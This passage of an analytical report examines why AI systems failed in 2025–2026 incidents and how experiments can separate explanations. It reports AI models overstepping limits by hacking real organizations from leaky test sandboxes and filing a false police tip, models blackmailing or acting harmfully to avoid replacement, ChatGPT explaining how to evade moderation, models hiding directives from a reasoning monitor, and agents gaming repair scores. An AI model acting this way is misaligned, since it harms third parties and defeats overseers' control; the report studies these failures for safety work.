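| Inherent vulnerability | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Unclear |
| System | Supported | Possible | Supported | Unclear |

A second reader could reasonably change at least 7 of the 18 codes outside the Astra column, including the two "supported" codes for the system explanation. The failures reached real people because OpenAI launched GPT-4o and AISI allowed internet access, but neither decision made a model flatter or attack anyone. A reader who counts only causes of the behavior would change both codes to "unlikely".

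Transfer could be coded "supported" in two cases, because retraining greatly improved GPT-5's mental health scores and Anthropic's added tasks reduced biased reasoning. Specification would be "supported" for GPT-4o if underspecified training and testing count as a specification problem. For Mythos 5, specification becomes possible if the instructions left the limits of the exercise unclear, and shallow training becomes possible if momentum and the early-token effect have the same source.

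### How far company explanations can be trusted

A company's explanation can change within weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic described its earlier incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, after replaying transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A reader classifying the July account would probably have chosen the system explanation, but the September account gives more support to the conflict explanation.

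Companies also have reasons to prefer some explanations over others. OpenAI is defending lawsuits over GPT-4o, and any developer would rather blame a problem it has already fixed. AISI's separate investigation makes the Mythos 5 findings more credible, although AISI set up the test that went wrong.

The cases are also far from a random sample. They come from two companies and became known because users complained, people sued, a security monitor raised an alarm or a company announced a decision. Unnoticed failures don't lead to published explanations, so the number of "supported" codes isn't a measure of how common each cause is. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem for its own incidents by scanning about 481 million transcripts, and found no further cases of similar severity. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents because it didn't include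 all the transcripts with internet access. The Mythos 5 results are especially hard to apply to ordinary use, because AISI's test conditions don't reflect how companies release models to the public.

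## Case reports of failures traced to the system around the model

Training may explain why GPT-4o flattered people and why Mythos 5 kept attacking. In other cases, the people who wrote a model's instructions, set up its test or handled its alerts seem to have contributed more than the people who trained it. To help sort these cases, we can ask whether a better-trained model would have prevented the harm in the same system, and whether a better system would have prevented it with the same model. Often the answer to both is yes.

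### Accidents without a broken part

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the common practice of tracing an accident back along a chain of events to a failed part or a careless operator misses the causes of many disasters. They draw on Charles Perrow, who wrote in 1984 that failure is a normal behavior of a complex system, and on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that the way parts interact can cause an accident even when no part has failed.

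Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it would be safe in the new 737 MAX-8 airliner. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, in ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. A language model's safety score has a similar weakness, because testers measure it with particular instructions and tools, and a product may use different ones.

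Engineers who take this view start with a loss they want to prevent, such as a death or a break-in. They work back to hazards, which are states that could lead to that loss. Then they either redesign the system so the hazard can't arise or add a control that brings the system back to a safe state. If the hazard is that an AI agent in a hacking test can reach a real company's computers, cutting the network connection removes it. Training the agent to stay inside the test is a control, which has to work every time.

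Kroll and colleagues argue that good results on safety tests are necessary but do not establish safety. They call safety an emergent property, meaning that it depends on the whole arrangement of models, people and incentives. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the same argument about deployed AI in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. They ask, for example, whether permissions hold up under attack, whether safety lasts through long use, and whether the organization can still intervene when something goes wrong. Fixing one part of a system can also cause problems in another. Letting a model look things up, for instance, makes its answers more accurate but exposes it to prompt injection.

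Neither paper measures how often this kind of accident happens with AI. The systems view is also hard to refute, because an investigator who looks far enough can always find a manager, a deadline or a missing check that contributed. It becomes more useful when someone asks whether a specific change to the system would have prevented the harm.

### Grok's instructions

On the social network X, people can tag xAI's chatbot Grok, which then replies in public. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. xAI said that on 14 May someone had bypassed the company's review and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

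In July Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI blamed a software update that had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt and stayed active for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, but it published no figures. Chan calls the July change unauthorized, but xAI used that word for an earlier change, in May.

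In May the model followed its system prompt, which is roughly what developers train models to do. A model trained more strongly to put accuracy and relevance first might have ignored the instruction, but a technical barrier that stopped employees from changing the prompt on their own would have been a simpler and more reliable protection.

Better training would probably have made more difference in July. A model can match the tone of a post without repeating its hatred, and one trained more firmly against hate speech would probably have written something much milder under the same instructions. xAI acknowledged that the instructions had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values. This fits the conflict explanation, except that the competing goal came from the prompt rather than the training reward. xAI called the cause independent of the underlying language model, which is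 true of the software update, but the replies probably also depended on how the model was trained.

### Hacking tests with a way out

Several AI companies test their models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into another machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had hacked three real organizations during such exercises, according to the Associated Press. The scenario was fictional, but the models could reach computers outside the exercise.

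Six days later Meta reported that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security startup. Irregular said it was the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, again in tests run by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

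Anthropic, Meta and Google train their models separately, so a fault in the shared testing arrangements is an obvious possible cause. A properly closed network would have prevented every one of these break-ins, whichever model was being tested. But the models may also be at fault, since all three companies may have trained theirs to pursue a goal too hard. The Associated Press doesn't report how many models in the same tests reached an outside machine and stopped, which would be useful to know.

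A better-trained model could also have prevented the harm, but the task made this unusually difficult. The testers had told the model to break into something, so refusing to hack would have defeated the exercise's purpose. The model had to notice that a particular machine wasn't part of the exercise. Better judgment would probably have helped, since Anthropic later found biased reasoning in its models.

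On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. The AI had reduced guardrails because it was supposed to be in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Testers have to let a model use a dangerous ability in order to measure it, and isolation makes this acceptable. Because the guardrails had been reduced on the assumption that the sandbox was isolated, there was less to stop the attack once the isolation failed. Better isolation would have prevented the harm without any change to the model.

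### The false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on the police site, which takes tips about murders from the public. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about a case. The submission was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

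This comes close to an accident in which every part worked as intended. The selection was random by design, the website accepted a visitor's message as it should, and filling in a form is a natural example task for a page that contains one. The harm was small and came from having a model act on pages that belong to real institutions.

Either a better-trained model or a better system would have prevented the incident. The model could have chosen to read the page or summarize a case, and even a model that has to practice on forms shouldn't claim knowledge of a murder. The system could have used saved copies of web pages or blocked submissions. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic is modifying its training to make further misbehavior less likely. For this job, blocking submissions would be more dependable, because it would also cover pages that nobody thought to include in the training.

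Kasneci and Kasneci recommend separating the part that proposes an action from the part that authorizes it. Software would allow low-risk actions but require a person's confirmation for medium-risk ones and an independent check for high-risk ones. Under this scheme, Claude could have drafted the tip but not sent it. Sorting the actions is difficult because software that received only "submit form" couldn't distinguish a police tip from a newsletter subscription. A person asked to confirm thousands of forms might also stop reading them.

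### Warnings and what happened next

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios of gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later the user, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) recounts these events, which the Wall Street Journal first reported and OpenAI later confirmed.

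The software that looks for dangerous conversations therefore worked, and the failure, if there was one, was in the response. The user soon opened a second account and kept using it until the attack. OpenAI disclosed that account only after the shooting. A system that recognized banned users, or a lower threshold for calling the police, might have led to earlier intervention.

But a lower threshold also leads to more mistaken reports. Suppose a company flags 10,000 users for violent content and 5 of them are planning an attack. If it reports everyone, 9,995 of the reports are mistaken. If staff report only the 200 most worrying users, and those include 4 of the 5 attackers, the police receive 196 mistaken reports and aren't told about one attacker. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI would need its own figures to judge whether its threshold was reasonable at the time.

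The model failed as well. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports, from chat records and people familiar with them, that ChatGPT refused some violent requests at first but complied when the user repeated or changed them. After the user described the ban, the chatbot explained how to phrase violent content so that moderation wouldn't flag it. That advice undermined the monitoring meant to catch the model's mistakes. Better training could have prevented both the advice and the help with violent planning.

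It might not have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew of other worrying behavior, and a threat-assessment expert told Mother Jones that attackers usually have several complex motives. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT pushed the user toward the attack. OpenAI denies the allegation.

Training has even less to do with how quickly a company reports a failure. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend." The public learned of the incident on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive,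 Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it.

Other disclosures in 2026 took about as long. The table uses the dates that Associated Press gives.

| Incident | Date | Made public | Days between | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September | At least 110 | Google, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Agents try to hack Canada's national archive | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 111 from the second attempt | Transluce |
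| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 | Australia's prime minister |
| Claude sends the false police tip | 18 July | 9 October | 83 | Anthropic |

Transluce couldn't confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The dates also don't show when each company learned what had happened. A three-month delay could mean that a company was slow to find the break-in and needs better monitoring, or that it found the break-in quickly but waited to report it and needs a different reporting policy. Better training might have kept the model out of the Medicare portal, but it would not have got the news to the Australian government sooner.

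### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model launches, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. The Indian Express reports in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* that he also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. He mainly criticizes a culture that he thinks leads OpenAI to rush from one launch to the next and fix problems as they appear.

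OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). The first point is nearly true by definition, since the approach relies on learning from failures. It is a serious objection only if a failure could do permanent damage. Robinson thinks one could, and he warns of an irreversible loss of control.

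Discovering some problems only after release is hard to avoid, because earlier tests miss things. GPT-4o's flattery got through OpenAI's checks and became obvious once millions of people had the model. Many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests or training, before any release, so slower launches wouldn't directly have prevented them. Robinson's complaint about weak safeguards inside OpenAI fits those incidents better. He mentions the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

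He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and layers of redundancy so that one human error can't lead to disaster. He also wants better training, based on new science, to make sure that more capable models will choose safely when no one is watching, and he wants that science before anyone builds them.

Redundancy works well only if the layers fail separately. Suppose a model helps with 2 percent of dangerous requests, a filter misses 10 percent of them and a monitor misses 20 percent. If the three fail independently, 0.04 percent of dangerous requests get through. If the overall rates stay the same but 1 percent of the requests use a disguise that gets past all three, at least 1 percent get through, 25 times as many. Kroll and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates as in the first calculation, where planners treat failures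 as random and conclude that a disaster is too unlikely to worry about. ChatGPT's advice on avoiding moderation shows how one layer can weaken another.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it is also working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't answer Robinson's complaint about redundancy. To judge that complaint, an outsider would need to know what protections each experiment had and how often they had failed together. Robinson's long experience makes him a well-informed witness, but the published extracts from his essay contain no failure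 rates.

Developers who build software on models that someone else trained make decisions like these too. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86 and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents. Most of the developers knew what could go wrong, but they often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. They blamed poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance, among other things. A developer who picks an unsuitable model may spend the rest of the project trying to correct for it with prompts and filters.

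### When "system failure" excuses the model

The Associated Press notes that industry critics blame many of the 2026 incidents on security lapses at the companies. That diagnosis can understate the model's responsibility, because developers train models to be safe partly for cases where instructions are bad or sandboxes leak. A locksmith hired to test a client's doors isn't to blame for being given the wrong address, but the error is little excuse if the locksmith notices a stranger's family photographs in the hall and still opens the safe.

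The Mythos 5 replays support this objection, because other models in the same position attacked far less often. Those models may have noticed they were being tested, however. Calling the incident a failure of internet access would hide the most important thing Anthropic learned from it.

Blaming the model can be just as convenient. Kroll and colleagues criticize much AI safety work for shifting responsibility onto front-line developers and users while leaving the organization's incentives unchanged. A company that retrains the model after every incident may never investigate why its test agents could reach a police website.

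If a better model and a better system would each have prevented a harm, both the model and the system are among its causes. This applies to the July Grok posts, the police tip and probably the hacked organizations. The long delay before news of the Medicare access came out was a purely organizational failure, since even a perfectly trained model couldn't have shortened it. Closing a test's network connection prevents any model later run in that test from using it, including a worse model. Better training also helps when the same model is used in other products whose builders forgot to close the connection.

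## Experiments that can separate the explanations

The model, its instructions and the surrounding product all contribute to an incident at once, and investigators can't vary them afterward. In an experiment, researchers can change one and hold the others constant. Many published experiments are less informative because the team only repairs a model, counts fewer failures and concludes that it had found the cause.

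### Why a successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis

A repair can work for a reason its designers didn't have in mind. Recovery examples, which teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening, also give it more safety training on a wider range of text. The GPT-4o rollback removed the extra flattery, but it also undid every other change in the update.

Different repairs can also reduce the same failures, so a test can separate two diagnoses only if they predict different results on it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* compared a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on recovery examples with one trained on harmful insertions. When the researchers supplied the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the two copies gave harmful content 20.9 and 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.3 percent for a copy trained on plain refusals. That test alone could not show which diagnosis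 was better. When the researchers instead inserted 100 harmful tokens into a refusal, the rates were 34.3 percent for the copy trained on recovery examples and 5.9 percent for the copy trained on harmful insertions.

Models can also behave similarly for different internal reasons, so counting refusals doesn't show whether two training methods have the same effect inside a model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: with example answers, with example answers that included written reasons, and with a method that learns from preferences between answers. Training with reasons produced a distinct way of computing a refusal in all three models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found more similarity among the training methods it compared. In four model families, a refusal direction taken from a model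 trained on example answers still worked after all but one of the other methods.

### Copies of one model with a single change each

The cleanest design starts with copies of one base model. Researchers give every copy the same ordinary training, make one change to each, and test them all on the same requests.

| Change to the copy | Explanation it tests | Where failures should fall most |
|---|---|---|
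| Refusals that start after a harmful opening | Shallow training | Answers that someone else has begun |
| Clearer rules, and examples rewritten to fit them | Specification | Requests on which the old rules were vague or contradictory |
| Separate rewards for helpfulness and safety | Conflict | Requests that push hard for an answer |
| Examples in more languages, formats and lengths | Transfer | Plain requests in the newly covered forms |
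| More ordinary safety training | None, as a control | No particular place |

The last column matters more than the total number of failures. If clearer rules reduced failures just as much where the old rules were already clear, the reduction probably came from the extra training rather than the clarity. The inherent-vulnerability explanation has no row because it predicts only that some attack will defeat every copy. Testing the system explanation requires testing the product as well as the model.

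All the copies should share one pretraining run, because Chang and colleagues found that changing the random seed in pretraining changes which jailbreaks work. Researchers should repeat the later training with several seeds and include harmless requests to catch over-refusal. They should also match the amount of training data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains reasoning models on refusals that the models wrote themselves, and one of the rival methods in its main comparison had a much smaller training set. A model trained with that method on ThinkSafe's prompts still gave harmful answers 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for ThinkSafe, so the number of prompts didn't explain the gap. *HARC* (2026), which links a model's internal signals of harm and refusal, used the same training texts for its own method and for ordinary fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra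 term in its training objective.

Yuan and colleagues used most of these controls when they compared safe-completion training with refusal training. They kept the architecture, the pretraining text, the amount of safety training and the rest of the later training the same. Outside reviewers found a safety gap of 3 percentage points between the two controlled models and 5 points between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in much more than safety training. Someone who saw only the second comparison might have credited the new method with all 5 points. But safe-completion training uses new kinds of example answers as well as a new reward, so the controlled models differed in both. Only the reward bears directly on the conflict explanation, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

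*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether variety in training matters. It trained a model to refuse while software pushed the model's internal activations toward other behavior. A copy trained without pushes learned its training examples fastest and fitted them best, but was much easier to break. Using a single push in each round helped somewhat, and using many different ones helped far more. A selection of 64 dissimilar pushes worked as well as the full set. These results resemble what the transfer explanation predicts, but the experiment varied the pushes inside the model, not the kinds of request it received.

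The largest comparison of this type used AI agents to invent the repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures, including jailbreaks and sycophancy, each on one small open model. The agents proposed roughly 150 scored repairs per failure, and each repair got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a repair achieved:

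gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A repair that raises the share of safe answers from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results of the n tests with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. If a repair closes 0.8 of the gap on each of two kinds of jailbreak and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 0.53 but its geometric mean is zero, so a repair that fixes only some of the symptoms scores badly.

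For all ten failures, the top repair also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their repairs didn't carry over to new tests. But the agents were looking for whatever worked, so to test an explanation with these results, someone would have to sort the repairs by the explanation behind each and check whether they helped where that explanation predicts they would.

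### Anthropic's repairs for blackmail

Some of the best comparisons concern agentic misalignment, in which a model acting as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic considered three explanations for this behavior in tests of its Claude 4 models. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, other training might have taught habits that carried over badly, or safety training might have left gaps where the models fell back on what they learned in pretraining.

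The table gives the average rate for Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned actions (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 30 | about 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | about 1 |
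| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The second row is evidence against the simplest form of the transfer explanation. The training scenarios closely resembled the tests and every example showed the right action, so if unfamiliarity were the whole problem, this training should have nearly fixed it. Changing what the answers said helped much more. Anthropic repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

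The advice data was much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to advise. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 percent, so better answers made a large difference even when the situations stayed the same.

Anthropic concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of those chats, but left the users' requests unchanged, a model improved faster on the tests. Anthropic describes the improvement as substantial in the introduction but as "small but significant" in the results section. The researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement.

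To rule out the first two reasons, Anthropic points out that the models kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement is good evidence that those tasks didn't reward blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about habits from other training, which the experiment left out.

### Crossing two changes

Researchers need four copies of the model: one trained with only the first repair, one with only the second, one with both, and one with neither. The first two show what each repair does alone. The following numbers are invented.

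Suppose the original model fails on 1,000 requests. Deeper training removes 300 of these failures, clearer rules remove 250, and the two together remove 400. If the combined copy fixes exactly the failures that at least one repair fixes alone, then

removable by either repair = 300 + 250 − 400 = 150

| Failures | Number |
|---|---|
| Only deeper training removes them | 150 |
| Only clearer rules remove them | 100 |
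| Either repair removes them | 150 |
| Neither removes them | 600 |

Adding the two separate results counts 150 failures twice and gives a total of 550 explained failures. There is also no single correct share of failures to attribute to shallow training, because deeper training removes 30 percent of the failures if it comes first, but only 20 percent of the remaining 750 if a developer has already clarified the rules.

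The totals can also hide failures that only the combined repairs fix. Suppose the lists of fixed requests show that 200 failures, not 150, could be fixed by either repair alone. The two lists would then cover only 350 different failures, so at least 50 of the 400 would have needed both repairs. Researchers therefore have to record the result for every request, and run each request several times so that they don't mistake a chance refusal for a repair. They also have to check for new failures on requests that the original model handled well.

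### Training on the text of a specification

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied two kinds of training independently. After pretraining, they trained some models on a large collection of AI-written documents discussing the rules the models were supposed to follow. They then trained some models on example conversations that followed those rules.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the text might matter. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as favoring cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical examples of the cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the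 second took more pro-American political positions. The examples generalized differently depending on the earlier explanation, which is direct evidence that examples can underspecify a value. However, a cheese preference is much easier to reinterpret than a refusal to help with a bomb.

The main experiment tested whether an email agent would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. With both documents and examples, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. With examples that included written-out reasoning, but no documents, the rates were 48 and 14 percent. Li and colleagues say that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the combined result, but that claim fits the Qwen2.5-32B results better than the Qwen3-32B results.

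The documents' advantage could disappear with enough examples. The researchers raised the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. In Qwen3-32B, examples with reasoning eventually brought the failure rate close to zero with or without the documents. The documents seem to have made learning from examples much more efficient, but at least in that model they weren't needed to remove the failures. Each of these larger comparisons used only one training seed.

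Li and colleagues also varied the specification itself, writing three versions that shared five core rules. One had only the rules, one explained the reasons behind them, and one divided them into many smaller rules, making it about as long as the version with explanations. The amount of training was the same for all three. Qwen2.5-32B distorted its safety rules to justify a harmful action in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the smaller rules and 2 percent with the explanations. The rates for Qwen3-32B, in the same order, were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

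This is the most direct published test of the specification explanation covered here, because the written rules changed while the amount of training stayed the same. The result shows that a specification's content can affect behavior in situations the examples didn't cover, but not that the bare rules were contradictory or unclear to a human reader. Longer specifications probably also produced more varied documents, so some of the benefit may come from wider coverage, as the transfer explanation would predict.

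### Varying harm and conflict separately

Researchers can also vary two features of a prompt independently, without retraining the model. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave models a hidden instruction in the system prompt and told them not to mention their instructions. Another AI model read only their written reasoning and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be following a hidden instruction. Harmful instructions were easier to detect than harmless ones.

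Harm might not have been the reason, because the system prompts also gave the model the role of an expert, and a harmful instruction usually conflicts with what an expert would advise. So the researchers wrote harmful instructions that suited the role and harmless ones that didn't. Judges who didn't know which group each instruction was written for rated them all for harm and fit with the role.

| Instruction | Suspicion, Qwen3-14B | Suspicion, GLM-5.1 | Rated harm | Rated fit |
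|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, suits the role | 50.5 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 78.7 |
| Harmless, conflicts with it | 71.3 | 76.5 | 8.9 | 51.2 |
| Harmful, suits the role | 68.0 | 77.7 | 22.7 | 58.3 |
| Harmful, conflicts with it | 79.0 | 85.5 | 72.1 | 8.1 |

Shi and colleagues used the judges' ratings in a regression to estimate the effects of harm and of poor fit with the role, each with the other held constant. A worse fit clearly raised suspicion, and harm had no statistically significant effect of its own. Both seem to matter in the suspicion scores alone, but the harmful instructions written to suit the role were rated a worse fit than the harmless ones, so some of their effect may have come from conflict with the role.

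The paper presents this as support for the conflict explanation rather than proof, because the attempt to vary harm only partly worked. Harmful instructions that suited the role were rated only 22.7 for harm, compared with 72.1 for those that conflicted with it. Across the four group averages, rated harm and rated fit correlate at −0.95, so the experiment could do little to separate their effects.

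The study measured how well models concealed an instruction, not whether they gave harmful help, so it's useful here mainly for its design. A test of chatbot failures could vary the harmfulness of a request and the pressure to answer it independently, then count harmful answers. Blind judges should rate the prompts for harmfulness and insistence before the models see them. If the more harmful requests were also more insistent, the researchers could then rewrite them.

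### Replaying an incident with and without the product

Investigators can test the system explanation by replaying a failed conversation on both the bare model and the full product. They need the exact model version, the system prompt, the conversation, everything the tools returned, any stored memories and the settings. If the model could act on the outside world, they also need simulated tools so that the replay can't repeat the harm.

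Models don't always give the same answer, so one replay isn't enough. If a failure occurs once in 200 attempts on average, there is about a 61 percent chance that it won't appear in 100 replays. The table shows how an investigator might interpret invented results from 100 replays of each kind.

| Failures, bare model | Failures, full product | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | The model's training |
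| 5 | 60 | The system prompt, missing context or a switch to another model |
| 60 | 5 | Why the safeguards didn't stop the failure on the day |
| 0 | 0 | Differences between the replay and the original |

If the results differ, the investigators can restore one part of the product at a time until the failure comes back. They can also run the old and new models in each version of the product, which helps if a company changed both the model and the product after an incident.

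A fixed replay, such as OpenAI's replay of the GAO requests, can't show how an attacker would adapt. Models may also behave differently if they detect that the situation is artificial. Investigators can reduce that problem by keeping the original tool outputs and editing as little as possible, as Anthropic did in its replays of the Mythos 5 attack.

### Recording predictions before a test

Almost any result can seem to fit an explanation once researchers know what happened. To prevent this, supporters of each explanation can publish their predictions before anyone tests a new model.

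Suppose a developer announces that its next model will have safety training in 30 more languages and no other important change. Supporters of the transfer explanation give an 80 percent chance that harmful answers in those languages will fall by at least half. Supporters of the conflict explanation give it 30 percent, because the pressure to be helpful hasn't changed. A fall that large would favor the transfer explanation by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. That is weak evidence, but five independent results with the same probabilities would together favor it by about 135 to 1. A smaller fall, or none, would favor the conflict explanation by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1.

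Before generating 1,200 responses from Qwen3-14B in another part of their study, Shi and colleagues declared four statistical tests and predicted that steering the model toward concealment would make it mention its instructions less often in its reasoning. The trend across three strengths of steering was statistically significant, but the simple comparison between positive steering and none was not. Because the researchers had declared both tests in advance, readers know that they didn't add the trend test after the simpler comparison failed.

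Chen and colleagues required their AI agents to describe each repair and its motivation before training, and froze the description so that nobody could revise it to fit the result. A repair can still score well by luck. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, and in some of those runs the agent had resubmitted an unchanged repair in the hope of a better score. Even without cheating, the best of about 150 noisy scores will usually be too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A written motivation is also less useful than a numerical prediction, because a repair can score well for reasons that aren't in its description.

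### What outsiders can't test

Outside researchers can train matched copies of open models, but not of Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra. They don't have those systems' base models, training examples or reward models, so they can't remove one part of the safety training and see which failures return. They can change a prompt's wording to learn what triggers a failure, but usually can't tell whether a missing training example or a badly weighted reward caused it.

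Outsiders also have difficulty replaying conversations. A customer has the conversation but may not know the full system prompt, the filter results or which model answered, and the company may have withdrawn that version. Testing predictions made in advance requires less access, but the developer still has to disclose what it changed. Otherwise, a correct prediction that a new model will fail less often fits nearly every explanation.

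Measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use requires data about that use. OpenAI's researchers can draw test prompts from ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders can't. Public tests contain requests that researchers chose, and they may include far more of one kind of failure than real conversations do. An experiment could correctly find that deeper training removes 30 percent of the failures on a public test and still give a poor estimate of the share it would remove in the product.

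Chen and colleagues had access to an early checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Opus 4.8. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained this checkpoint on about 2,400 examples, after which its scores on the ten failures came close to those of the released model. The agent's training and the released model's training were different but produced similar scores, so the scores couldn't show what had been wrong with the checkpoint.

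Developers could keep their training data private and still let outsiders run their own requests on checkpoints from before and after each training stage. This would show at which stage a failure appeared or went away, but not which training examples caused it.
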